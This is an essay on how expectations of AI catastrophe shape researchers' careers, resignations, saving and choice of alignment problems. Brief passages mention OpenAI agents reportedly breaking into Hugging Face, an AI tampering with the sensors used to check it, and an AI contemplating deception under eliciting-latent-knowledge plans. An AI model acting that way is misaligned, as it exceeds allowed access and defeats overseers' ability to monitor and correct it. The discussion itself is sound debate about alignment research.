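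Commentators suggested other motives. Landymore complained that the letter was "painfully devoid of specifics" and said such resignations often advertise the person leaving or a new startup, though he conceded that any ulterior motive Sharma had did not seem to involve the AI industry. PC Gamer's writer wondered whether Sharma's stock had just vested. Neither gave evidence. Sharma's announced plans are weak evidence too, since people change their plans and someone who wants to be invisible is unlikely to publish progress reports.

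### Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 is the best documented of these cases and the least like quiet despair. He spent nearly all of his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, and switched to safety research only a week before he resigned. A friend had tried to persuade him to give up pretraining work because it could be dangerous for the world, according to Hindustan Times, but he carried on. He chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports. He said that switching to safety research did not lift a "feeling of impending doom", according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

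The former Anthropic researcher at first meant only to leave. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." He later concluded that the resignation itself could be useful. If he had acted only on his first thought, he would have refused to take part but made no protest, and outsiders would have seen another engineer changing jobs.

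*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation thread in full. Coxon was alarmed but not hopeless. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", but that he was optimistic about coordination. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he thought warning shots of this kind had made agreements on pace between American companies more viable. He did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and thought that doing so might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. This amounts to a brief theory of change in which insiders speak up, companies and governments agree to slow down,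 and researchers gain time to understand the systems.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win kept growing. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected companies under such pressure to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months and gave up shares that would have vested after six, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss his resignation as a way to raise Anthropic's value, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

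Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon offered no proof, specific misconduct or legislation, and so was more likely to create anxiety than change. She was right that he had not exposed any wrongdoing. Coxon agrees that he is not a whistleblower and says he repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. But his thread did name measures, including agreements on pace and a temporary ban, though it gave no detail on how to bring them about. Other critics allege a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon told his interviewers that he decided alone and only then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Hindustan Times notes that those people quickly amplified his statements, but that is compatible with his account.

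Within a week, Coxon was due to appear with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as Curi (2026) reported in a second Axios *Scoop*. He said he might write independent commentary or, later, work for an auditing or transparency body, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. On 5 October he appeared at a New York City Council hearing at the invitation of the council's speaker, as Cattan and Nahmias (2026) explain in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*. He called the companies extremely reckless and suggested that some kind of slowdown at the frontier might be necessary, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* ("AI expert repeats warning of 'extinction of humanity'"). Coxon probably put more effort into lowering AI risk in the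 month after he quit than in most of the three years before.

People who make AI more capable can also hope to do some good by stopping. Mowshowitz quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He left even though he enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues. A safety researcher can reason the same way only if she thinks her work does more to speed AI up than to make it safe.

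### Leaving to end suffering

One former AI safety worker, whose reason for leaving had little to do with protest, argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people can end their own suffering completely within this lifetime, using methods developed over thousands of years. The writer claimed to know this from experience and gave the Buddha as the main historical example. The writer then asked why, if this is possible, anyone should put it off to work on AI.

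The post's answer depends on how much the work can achieve. If advanced AI will arrive in ten years and kill everyone unless people take a certain easy step, then it makes sense to spend the ten years on safety and end one's suffering afterwards. But the more likely it is that humanity will fail whatever one does, or succeed without one's help, the stronger the case for ending suffering now and helping others to do so. These two cases are the flat ends of a logistic curve, where extra effort changes little. The writer thought effortless success unlikely, so the decision depended on whether the problem was tractable and whether one person's efforts could make a difference.

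Of these departures, this one comes closest to the argument that a low chance of success is a reason to stop. But the writer did not express despair. They took AI risk seriously, denied telling anyone else to quit, and wanted to spend their time on a goal that seemed larger and more certain. That goal was not everyday pleasure, such as beaches and restaurants. If the writer sincerely holds these beliefs and would return to AI safety on learning that the work could achieve more, the move fits the definition of reasoned reprioritization, whether or not the premise is right.

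The argument has two weaknesses. The writer had pursued both aims for years and saw no reason why others couldn't, so the possibility of ending suffering doesn't by itself show that anyone needs to leave. The writer also named only one valid reason to put safety first, which was that one expected to suffer less in the long run. But many people work on AI risk so that their children, or strangers, will live, and they can consistently accept more suffering for that. Readers downvoted the post without commenting, so nobody raised these objections there.

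### People who fade out

Public departures are poor evidence about quiet despair, because people who drift away have less reason to explain themselves and reporters prefer dramatic statements. In an invented example, a hundred people leave the field, ten in protest and ninety by drifting away. If eight of the protesters and one of the others publish their reasons, eight of the nine published statements come from protesters, who were only a tenth of those leaving. Published statements will overrepresent protesters whenever they are much more willing than others to explain themselves.

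Leaving quietly isn't evidence of despair either. Landymore's example of a quiet departure is Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI. Before he left, Cunningham protested in an internal message, accusing the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm.

Therapists hear from people who don't publish their reasons. In 2023 a psychotherapist with clients in AI safety described six patterns of distress, illustrating each with a composite character. He reported that these problems were far more common among his AI safety clients than among his others, though not unique to the field. His cases show that the patterns exist but not how often they occur, because people who seek therapy are not typical of a field and he didn't say how many clients he had.

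"Alex" is a machine learning engineer at a startup that tries to slow ageing. He believes that artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, will either destroy humanity or create a utopia in which nobody ages. His job seems pointless in both cases, so he quits. He also wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing. Alex isn't an AI safety researcher, and his reasoning doesn't require pessimism, because someone certain of utopia could quit for the same reason. He leaves out the futures in which such AI comes too late for people now growing old, or comes in time but neither kills nor cures them. If he gave those futures a combined chance of 30%, his work would keep 30% of the value he used to see in it, so it would be far from pointless, though he might still quit.

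"Dmitry", an undergraduate in the psychotherapist's post, thinks AI safety is the most important thing in his life and is always working on it or thinking about it. He burns out, doesn't understand what has happened, and becomes depressed because he can't work. He still believes the work matters. If he left the field then, a friend might assume he had concluded the cause was hopeless, when in fact he needed a rest. One reader wrote that Dmitry's burnout matched their own experience remarkably well and asked how to manage it.

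"Ezra" has just graduated after doing research on transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. He wants to work on AI safety, but everyone at the leading organisations seems so talented that he can hardly bring himself to try. When he does apply, every organisation rejects him, and he hears that dozens of bright young people compete for each position. He has bills to pay, so he takes a job outside the field, which makes him sad. Ezra gives up without ever having decided that humanity is doomed. A paid position might have kept him in the field, but he would have needed an income even with a lower p(doom). A reader who identified with Ezra had received feedback that they might not be cut out for top-level alignment research, but was still making progress in understanding the problem, only more slowly than others.

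## Spending, saving and enjoyment when little time is expected

Alex, the engineer who wondered whether to keep investing, exercising and flossing, had a practical question that pessimists face even if they never think of quitting. If a person will probably die young, her retirement savings will probably go to waste, and the trip she keeps postponing may never happen. Economists have a standard method for working out how much she should spend now. It supports spending more, though usually much less than everything she has.

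### What the life-cycle model recommends

The life-cycle model describes a person who divides her lifetime's money between the present and the future. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, added an unknown date of death, and Aase (2012) counts him among the first to do so. In the version that Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, sets out, she chooses a plan of spending that makes her total expected satisfaction as large as possible. Satisfaction at a future date t counts for less because she is impatient, at a yearly rate ρ, and because she may not be alive to feel it. If she runs a constant yearly risk of death λ, her chance of being alive at t is e^(−λt), so the weight on that date is:

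e^(−ρt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(ρ + λ)t)

A yearly risk of death therefore acts like extra impatience. To turn this into an amount of money, the model needs to know how satisfaction depends on spending. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which doubling her spending adds the same satisfaction whether she starts from $20,000 or $200,000. The best plan is the one she can't improve by moving a dollar from one date to another, and it gives:

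yearly spending = (ρ + λ) × total wealth

Total wealth means savings plus the present value of future earnings. The interest rate does not appear, because its two effects cancel under logarithmic utility. A higher rate makes later spending cheaper, which encourages her to save more, but it also makes her savings grow faster, which lets her spend more now.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%. Solving e^(−10λ) = 0.5 gives a yearly risk of about 6.9%. If she already discounts the future by 2% a year out of impatience, her yearly spending should rise from 2% of her wealth to about 8.9%, or about four and a half times as much. With interest at 2.5%, she would still have just over half her wealth after ten years if she survives.

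The formula assumes that she has nobody to leave money to, that money keeps its value until the end, and that she can borrow freely against her future pay. The last assumption matters a great deal for a young researcher, whose wealth is mostly future pay. An engineer might have $200,000 in savings and expect to take home $120,000 a year for another 35 years, a salary worth about $2.8 million today. Under the formula she would spend about $268,000 this year, but no bank will lend her the difference. Without borrowing, her best plan is to start by spending about $186,000 a year and gradually spend less until her savings run out after nearly seven years. She then lives on her pay and doesn't start saving for retirement until about 13 years before she stops work. Someone with this forecast could therefore reasonably pay nothing into a pension for two decades.

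For a person who minds lean years more than logarithmic utility implies (with a "relative risk aversion" of 2 instead of 1), the same forecast raises spending from about 2.3% of wealth to 5.7%.

The result depends most on what happens if she survives. With logarithmic utility and any pattern of risk, her yearly spending should be her wealth divided by the number of years she expects to live, with later years counted for less because of impatience. With 2% impatience and no risk, that number is 50. A constant 6.9% yearly risk cuts it to about 11. If that risk lasts only ten years, adding up to a 50% chance of death, and then disappears, the number is about 27 and she should spend only 3.7% of her wealth a year. A pessimist who thinks humanity will be safe once it has survived the arrival of superintelligence should therefore save much more than one who expects the danger to continue.

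Insurance could remove much of this problem if the risk were an ordinary early death. In Yaari's model, a person without heirs would put her savings into an annuity, which pays her a higher income for life because the company keeps the money of those who die early. No company can do this for extinction, because no customers would survive to receive that money.

### Six experts and their pensions

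In November 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts what they did with their own money. Mint, Ημέρα and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* ("The AI expert isn't saving for retirement") retold the interviews. The table below converts each forecast into a constant yearly risk and assumes 2% impatience. It counts "several decades" as 30 years and Mowshowitz's remaining lifetime as 40. It also treats every catastrophe as death, which exaggerates the risk for Gleave and Mowshowitz because their figures include disasters that people survive.

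| Expert | Forecast | Yearly risk | Formula's yearly spending, as a share of wealth | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | 0.5% | 2.5% | Saves more than before |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | 3.0% | 5.0% | Plans for retirement much as he would anyway |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% in a century, without a fundamental change of course | 6.9% | 8.9% | Pays in as much as he can |
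| Nate Soares | Over 50% in ten years | Over 6.9% | Over 8.9% | Has paid in nothing for about ten years |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, perhaps in five years | Over 13.9% | Over 15.9% | Spends no time on retirement planning |
| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction possible, no figure | – | – | Has not changed his plans |

Yampolskiy and Soares do opposite things, although their forecasts imply almost the same yearly risk. A 50% chance of extinction in each decade compounds to about 99.9% over a century, which is Yampolskiy's figure.

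Yampolskiy told Business Insider that a 99.9% chance of extinction still leaves 0.1%, and that if he lived in that future he would prefer not to be poor. The formula supports saving on his forecast, but a better reason is that he needs humanity to survive only until he retires, and his 0.1% is the chance that it survives the whole century. At a constant hazard rate of 6.9% a year, the chance of surviving another twenty years is about 25%.

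A simpler model with two periods, now and retirement, shows how much this difference matters. With logarithmic utility and no impatience, a person who has a chance q of reaching retirement should save q / (1 + q) of her money. She should save a fifth of it if her chance is 25%, but only about a thousandth if it is 0.1%, which would not justify the largest contributions the rules allow. According to Ημέρα, Yampolskiy can afford to make the maximum contributions and avoids luxury purchases. He also refuses to invest directly in laboratories that develop advanced AI.

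The same two-period model can test a rule of thumb from *how much money should we be saving for retirement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A contributor suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire, and saving that percentage of what you would normally save. The contributor suspects that the right amount is somewhat higher, and in the model it is. A person who is certain to reach retirement saves half her money, and a person with a 25% chance saves a fifth, which is 40% of the normal amount instead of the rule's 25%. The rule also treats savings as useless in every future with transformative AI. The contributor doesn't believe this, since governments might not pay everyone an income after machines take over the work.

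Gleave's reason for saving more is that he fears superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs, including his own, whereas the formula treats future earnings as certain. About half of his portfolio is in global share indexes, and he has substantial holdings in companies that would profit from an AI boom, including the data-centre firms CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix. If AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money on those shares but will have many years of pay to make up the loss. A researcher who expects either extinction or mass unemployment can have reasons both to spend and to save. Gleave gives more weight to unemployment because his estimate of the chance of extinction is low.

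Mowshowitz thinks most of the risk falls in the next two to twenty years. He still plans for retirement, partly because doing so gives him and his family security and peace of mind every year, whether or not he lives to retire. Kirsch, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, understands why some colleagues stop saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is so uncertain and people can still influence it. The seven personal finance and AI experts Business Insider consulted in January also advised people to keep saving.

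### What people do when they stop saving for retirement

Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement but kept working on AI safety. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he still has the 401(k), an American employer's retirement account, that he opened at Google. He left in 2014 to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he has worked since. He had earlier given The Atlantic his reason for not saving, "I just don't expect the world to be around," which Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* repeats. When Coxon contacted him shortly before resigning, Soares suggested that Coxon organise his coworkers instead, but he is now glad that Coxon ignored the suggestion. In Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’*, Soares describes his approach as doing what you can and then living a good life.

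An empty pension account does not show whether Soares spent the money, gave it away or kept it elsewhere, and neither do these reports.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* in May 2023. He was in his late twenties and was not paying into a 401(k) because he wanted his money within reach if AI led to armed conflict or some other disaster. Someone with that reason could still save half their salary in an ordinary bank account. By the time of the Atlantic report that Tangermann summarises, Hendrycks also expected humanity to be gone before he retired. The two reasons are compatible, but only the second removes the need to save.

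Saving for retirement can also make sense for people who expect to need the money soon. American savers can often withdraw from retirement accounts early if they pay income tax and a 10% penalty, and some accounts let them withdraw their own contributions without either. If an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar a worker contributes, and she owns that match immediately, her $1,000 becomes $1,500. After a 10% penalty she has $1,350 before income tax, so she would gain by contributing even if she expected to need the money in two years. Someone who turns down the match has probably not done this calculation, or sees little use for money.

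Several other people have changed how they spend without retreating. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they were taking an extra, very expensive vacation. They could afford it partly because they were not saving for their children's college. The children were 8 and 6, and the Korineks expected them to grow up in a world where AI is smarter than most people. The couple were planning for a future in which their children are alive but a degree has lost its value. If they are wrong about the degree, the children will need money that their parents have already spent on travel.

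Rob Price's Business Insider feature *Bracing for all-powerful AI*, which the Chinese site Huxiu republished in October 2026, describes technology workers who plan to empty their retirement savings within a few years. Some of the people it describes, not all of whom work on safety, have tried hard drugs or thrown wild parties. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who left OpenAI, says in the article that he has less money each year, though he still works on AI forecasts. "Henry", a researcher at a small safety laboratory whose name Price changed, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He has sworn off dating to concentrate on preventing this, and he gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. In his spare time he was building a shelter against engineered germs from a pressurised tent and air filters. He planned to spend under $10,000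 on it, including three years of food.

Henry enjoys himself less because he expects to have little time. The same is true in some respects of Krueger, who told Business Insider that he had turned down huge financial incentives to work for technology companies and had decided not to have children. Joshua Clymer left Columbia University after his second year because he expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades and wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he could. He compared his situation to receiving a diagnosis and said it made him want to go home and hug his parents. None of the safety researchers in these accounts says he has given up the work to enjoy himself, though anyone who had would be less likely to give an interview.

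Optimism about AI can also lead people to save less. Elon Musk has told people not to worry about retirement savings because he expects AI to create such abundance that they won't need them, Dagens PS reports. Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School's pension research centre objected that greater wealth from AI would not guarantee that everyone shares in it.

### Fear of nuclear war and household saving

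The fear of nuclear war is the closest historical parallel with measured effects on saving. The economist Joel Slemrod's *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) compared private saving in the United States after the Second World War with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves towards midnight when it judges catastrophe to be closer. Americans tended to save less when the clock was nearer to midnight. But the *Bulletin* had moved the clock only about a dozen times, and other changes over the same years, such as inflation or the growth of public pensions, could have produced part of the pattern.

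Slemrod then compared about twenty rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990). Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about four percentage points lower, after he controlled for other influences on saving. For those extra people alone to account for the difference, each would have had to cut saving by about 40% of income, assuming they earned average incomes. The life-cycle formula could produce such a response, because one extra point of yearly risk raises the engineer's spending by $30,000, a quarter of her pay. But few households save 40% of their income, so most would have had to draw on their assets to cut saving by that much. Many people who did not call war likely may also have saved less out of fear, or the fearful countries may have differed in ways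 that Slemrod could not measure.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), co-written by the political scientist Bruce Russett, used a survey of Americans from the end of the Cold War. People who thought the risk of nuclear war had fallen were more likely to report saving more. Studying individuals avoids the problem of comparing whole countries, but the survey relied on people's own accounts of how their fears and savings had changed. Those who felt safer may also have felt more confident about their jobs.

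These studies make it plausible that fear of a shared catastrophe lowers saving, as the formula predicts, but they are weaker evidence of how much, and only a limited guide to AI researchers. A nuclear war might destroy a saver's bank but leave her alive, so even someone who expects to survive has a reason not to save. Advanced AI could instead make her shares worth far more before it kills her, or make money unnecessary. Most people in these studies were also members of the public who could do little about nuclear war and had no job preventing it, so we can't tell from their saving whether fear would have made them work less at such a job.

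### Enjoyment alongside work, and enjoyment instead of it

Essays about living with short timelines mostly recommend enjoying life more while continuing to work. *Dying with Whimsy* describes its writer's feeling that AI will radically transform the world in one to four years, with even odds of doom, and that this is mostly outside their control. The writer used to believe in delayed gratification, including saving hard to retire early, but now considers it an extreme waste of the time left to worry only about such things. The essay tells readers to take the trip, sing karaoke, wear the cat ears they have always wanted to, and spend money on whatever improves their lives.

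The same essay tells readers to do any useful work they can. It suggests alternating between looking for the most useful task and staying with one long enough to make progress, and it advises anyone who might be burnt out to consider a proper break. It also warns against physically dangerous activities, because things may still turn out fine. One reader summarized the position as saying that people can both live whimsically and work to save the world, in whatever balance they choose. Another doubted that cheerfulness was always wise, because there may be ways to stop the people responsible, and not using them could be cowardly and lazy.

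If the danger is a single gamble, the advice to spend is more moderate than it sounds. Someone who faces a 50% chance of death over the next two years, and is safe after that, should by the life-cycle formula spend about 3.9% of her wealth a year instead of 2%. That nearly doubles her spending without exhausting her savings. The essay's writer has a reason to spend more than this, because they expect that even survivors' actions may no longer matter, which would make money less valuable to those survivors.

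Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, is wary of living as if little time were left. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, she describes a Fast World, whose inhabitants expect AI to transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, in which there is always next year. She thinks people who try to reduce AI risk should work in the Fast World but not live in it. If she expected the world to end in two years, she could not fully share a friend's joy at getting engaged, because that joy looks forward to decades of marriage. She also fears coming to pity teenagers on their way to school, and she warns that feeling that chances are running out leads people to make choices about money, sex and drinking that they later regret. Her own pleasures include coffee in bed on Sundays and going to the same pub every other weekend.

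Sarah admits that her Slow World is a form of denial, but a person can get most of what Sarah wants from it without self-deception. Someone with a 50% chance of being alive in ten years can accurately think that a friend's marriage may last for decades, and under the formula they would already keep enough money for that possibility. Her argument is stronger as advice about attention, because someone who calculates the odds at every wedding will enjoy fewer weddings, even if the odds are right.

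Sarah and Soares both find support in C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted the bomb, if it came, to find people doing sensible and human things, such as playing tennis, instead of cowering. Sarah reads him as endorsing the Slow World. Soares, in Gioino's account, adds to Lewis's list, saying, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

Few people have argued in writing for enjoyment instead of work. Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong on 18 November whether shorter timelines had led them to stop saving, work less or start on a "bucket list". Neither of the two people who replied said they had. One argued that the prospect of a permanent underclass is a reason to save more, and that hurrying through a bucket list makes sense only if superintelligence will take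 away one of the opportunities on it. Extinction would take them all away, so this second objection applies only to people who expect to survive.

The other reply to Annapurna argued that a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the remaining 20%, in which she has her whole life ahead of her. The formula largely supports this if anyone who survives the two years is then safe. The optimal spending rate is about 9.4% of wealth a year, which leaves most of the money for a future she probably won't live to see. If the same yearly risk continued forever, the rate would be about 82%, and there would be little point in planning for old age.

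The same arithmetic applies to the engineer who resigns because he thinks the world has about five years left and goes sailing with his brother. If five years is his average estimate and the risk is constant, the risk is 20% a year. If he then budgets to spend all his savings in five years, he has a 37% chance of outliving his money. He can reduce that chance by spending less each year, or by keeping his skills fresh enough to return to work. Resigning also costs him his future pay, which for most people in mid-career is far larger than their savings. In the earlier example, savings make up only $200,000 of the other engineer's $3 million total wealth, so if she stopped earning for good, she could spend about $18,000 a year under the formula.

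People spend some of their wealth on leisure, so the life-cycle model gives a pessimist some reason to work less. An engineer who works late only to pay for a comfortable old age should go home earlier if she probably won't have one. But in the model, work produces only pay and cannot change the risk of extinction. If her work lowers that risk, she has to weigh evenings at home against how much her work improves everyone's chances of survival, and perhaps also against what she owes other people.

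### What people want when time is short

Laura Carstensen, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed socioemotional selectivity theory to explain how people's goals change when they expect to have less time. People who see a long future give priority to goals that will benefit them later, such as learning and meeting new people. When they see the future as short, they turn to what is emotionally meaningful now, often the company of those they already love. Older people usually have less time left, but the theory attributes the change to how much time people think they have, whatever their age.

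To test this, Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen (1990) asked people to imagine having a free half hour and to choose whether to spend it with a close family member, a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have a lot in common, or the author of a book they had just read. Older people tended to choose the family member. Younger people did not, unless they were asked to imagine that they would soon move across the country alone. When Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz (1999) asked people to imagine a medical advance that would add twenty years to their lives, the older people's preference for familiar company disappeared.

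Fung and her colleagues also found a similar effect as Britain's 1997 handover of Hong Kong to China approached. Younger residents came to prefer familiar companions too, and a year after the handover the difference between young and old had returned. This is closer to the situation of an AI pessimist, because a whole society faced the same deadline. However, Hong Kong's residents expected to survive the handover, and in all these studies people chose company for an imaginary half hour rather than deciding whether to leave a career.

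Carstensen's theory fits the pleasures that these essays and interviews describe, from evenings in the pub with housemates to Clymer's wish to hug his parents. It also suggests that researchers may lose interest in learning an unfamiliar method or meeting people outside their circle just when their work requires it. But emotional meaning is broader than enjoyment. A researcher might find it at home with her family or in a small team whose work she believes in, and the theory doesn't predict which she would choose.

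## Moving toward easier research problems

A researcher can work full time on AI safety and still avoid working on the danger she fears, by choosing problems on which progress is easier. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the joke behind the word "streetlighting", in which a drunk who lost his keys in the park searches for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Wentworth argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists do the same, working on easy problems instead of problems that plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

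The drunk knows that his keys are in the park, so his search resembles comfortable work. Most of the criticised researchers would say that the solution may well lie where they are looking, and if they are wrong, they are streetlighting sincerely. Wentworth expects nearly all of them to have a story about why their own work is an exception, and he doesn't try to refute them. He links to longer arguments elsewhere, takes it as given that the field is streetlighting, and tries to explain how this could have happened. He apologises for speculating about what other people think.

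### How selection favours easy problems

In Wentworth's main explanation, researchers can move toward easier problems as a group without anyone avoiding a hard one. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results. He feels he is making progress, his funders can see it, and he continues.

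Nobody in this story has behaved badly. Funders can easily tell whether Bob has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether it makes human survival more likely, so they fund visible output. If Alice had persisted, she might have burned out or lost her grant. One reader of the essay had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and unfunded, and had burned out after each attempt.

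A field can quickly move toward easier problems without any researcher changing topic, beliefs or mood, if people working on hard problems leave more often. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 people enter a field and half of them choose hard problems. Each year, 60% of those working on hard problems leave, compared with 20% of those working on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people still work on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, so 89% of those who remain work on easy problems. If the next 100 newcomers choose problems in the same proportions as the remaining researchers, only 11 start on hard problems. Three years later, fewer than 2% of the newcomers who remain work on hard problems.

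Wentworth notes that this kind of selection favours easy problems whether or not they are the right ones, so evidence of it would not show that the field has gone wrong. He thinks it acts on ideas as well as people. In another of his stories, the head of an AI company may be sincerely worried about the risks throughout, but wants to win the race and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's view of the risks rules out racing, while another's could be stretched to permit it. The company adopts the second view, and its staff end up with a version even more favourable to racing than the adviser's own.

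### Flinching from a hard problem

Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism because newcomers often drift toward easy problems before any funder has judged their work. Carol, another imaginary researcher, starts on ELK and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would notice the failure, so nobody could learn from it or train it away. She briefly wonders whether some method could work without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier within seconds.

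Carol justifies the easier problem after she has chosen it. She might declare the full problem impossible and add an assumption that removes the difficulty. She might call her easier version a useful step, or say that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful. He expects that if someone argues her out of one rationalisation, she will soon offer another.

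Most of those reasons can also be good ones. Scientists often solve a simplified problem first, and handing hard questions to better AI systems is a serious plan, though it has serious critics. If every defence of easy work counts as a rationalisation, no researcher can show that she didn't flinch. Wentworth's account does claim that Carol's attention moves before she finds a reason. Testing that would require observing her in the minutes after she meets the problem, because a paper she publishes a year later wouldn't show which came first.

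The available evidence is a handful of comments. One commenter asked whether researchers actually flinch from hard problems, and claimed that they win respect for pointing out a new difficulty such as sensor tampering. Another replied that flinching certainly happens and that people had been more open about it five years earlier, when they would say that the real problems were too hard, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would seek funding for something vaguely related to AI and safety. Such work is comfortable almost by definition, but the account is second-hand and describes a decision about income and friends more than a reflex. A teacher of problem solving, who sometimes tries to provoke moments when students might flinch, reported that they usually go quiet, and took the silence as a sign that they had begun to think.

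People who can see how to start on a problem have less reason to avoid it, so Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He blames the present situation largely on recruitment through student clubs.

### Soares on plans that miss the hard part

Soares had made a related argument in July 2022, in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. He most wanted people to work on a problem he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities begin to extend to many new domains at once, but the good behaviour its makers trained into it does not extend with them.

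One of Soares's examples is a plan for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Researchers would train a second system to report what the main AI knows, use its reports to catch the AI when it starts to contemplate deception, and train the deception out. Soares objects that the AI's sudden gains might not come from training, much as human technology built up through culture instead of genes, so researchers might not be able to correct the AI through training either. The AI's concepts might also change too fast for the reporting system to follow. He compares this to scanning mammals' brains as they evolve, and understanding their vision quite well, until one species starts doing abstract mathematics. If the reporting system did keep up, it would have made the same leap, and researchers would have to keep it honest too. He concludes that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away.

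A defender of the ELK work replied that Soares seemed to be saying only that ELK might go unsolved, and that the discussion was too vague to help. Soares warned that his versions of other people's views were imaginary and probably unfair, and he called everyone he criticised commendable. He was glad that some people looked for ways around the problem, but he complained that the field was full of contingency plans and almost nobody was working on the main plan. He would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans, each of which would solve the problem if it worked. He expected "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

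Wentworth and Soares differ slightly on which work addresses the core problems. In Wentworth's stories, Alice and Carol encounter a core problem in ELK, whereas Soares thinks a plan for solving ELK misses the core. Both can be right, since a plan for solving a hard problem can miss the hard part. But a newcomer who moved to ELK to escape Wentworth's criticism could still face Soares's.

### Replies to Wentworth

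One commenter agreed that most everyday alignment work is streetlighting but accused Wentworth of a nirvana fallacy, which means rejecting something real because it falls short of an ideal. The commenter compared him to language and vision specialists who used to say that neural networks only imitated understanding, so making them bigger was no progress toward intelligence. That view became hard to defend as the networks improved. A later reviewer of the essay cites Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway.

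Wentworth answered that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work was poor, but that in alignment the poor work was also what spread most successfully. His opponent replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI research too, since many academics disliked the early language model GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the paper on how models improve with scale. They found some common ground on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Wentworth thought the selection of work there was not too bad, and that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. His objection to this work therefore depends partly on how much time he thinks is left.

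Other commenters doubted that anyone knows which problems are hard in the relevant way. Theorists list different ones, and Paul Christiano, who did much to develop ELK, published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky. A researcher who refuses to leave what she considers the core problem may therefore spend a decade on an irrelevant one. The commenter who argued this guessed that such stubbornness had harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting had. Another commenter took nearly the opposite view to Wentworth's and called the theoretical work a castle in the clouds. This commenter thought that alignment became grounded only when researchers began to experiment on real models, and that the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to start.

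One commenter defended Bob's programme, arguing that the known objections to ELK and debate concern worst cases and that nobody has proved that a patchwork of such methods must fail. A researcher who gives up at the first theoretical obstacle also makes a mistake, even if the problem was hard.

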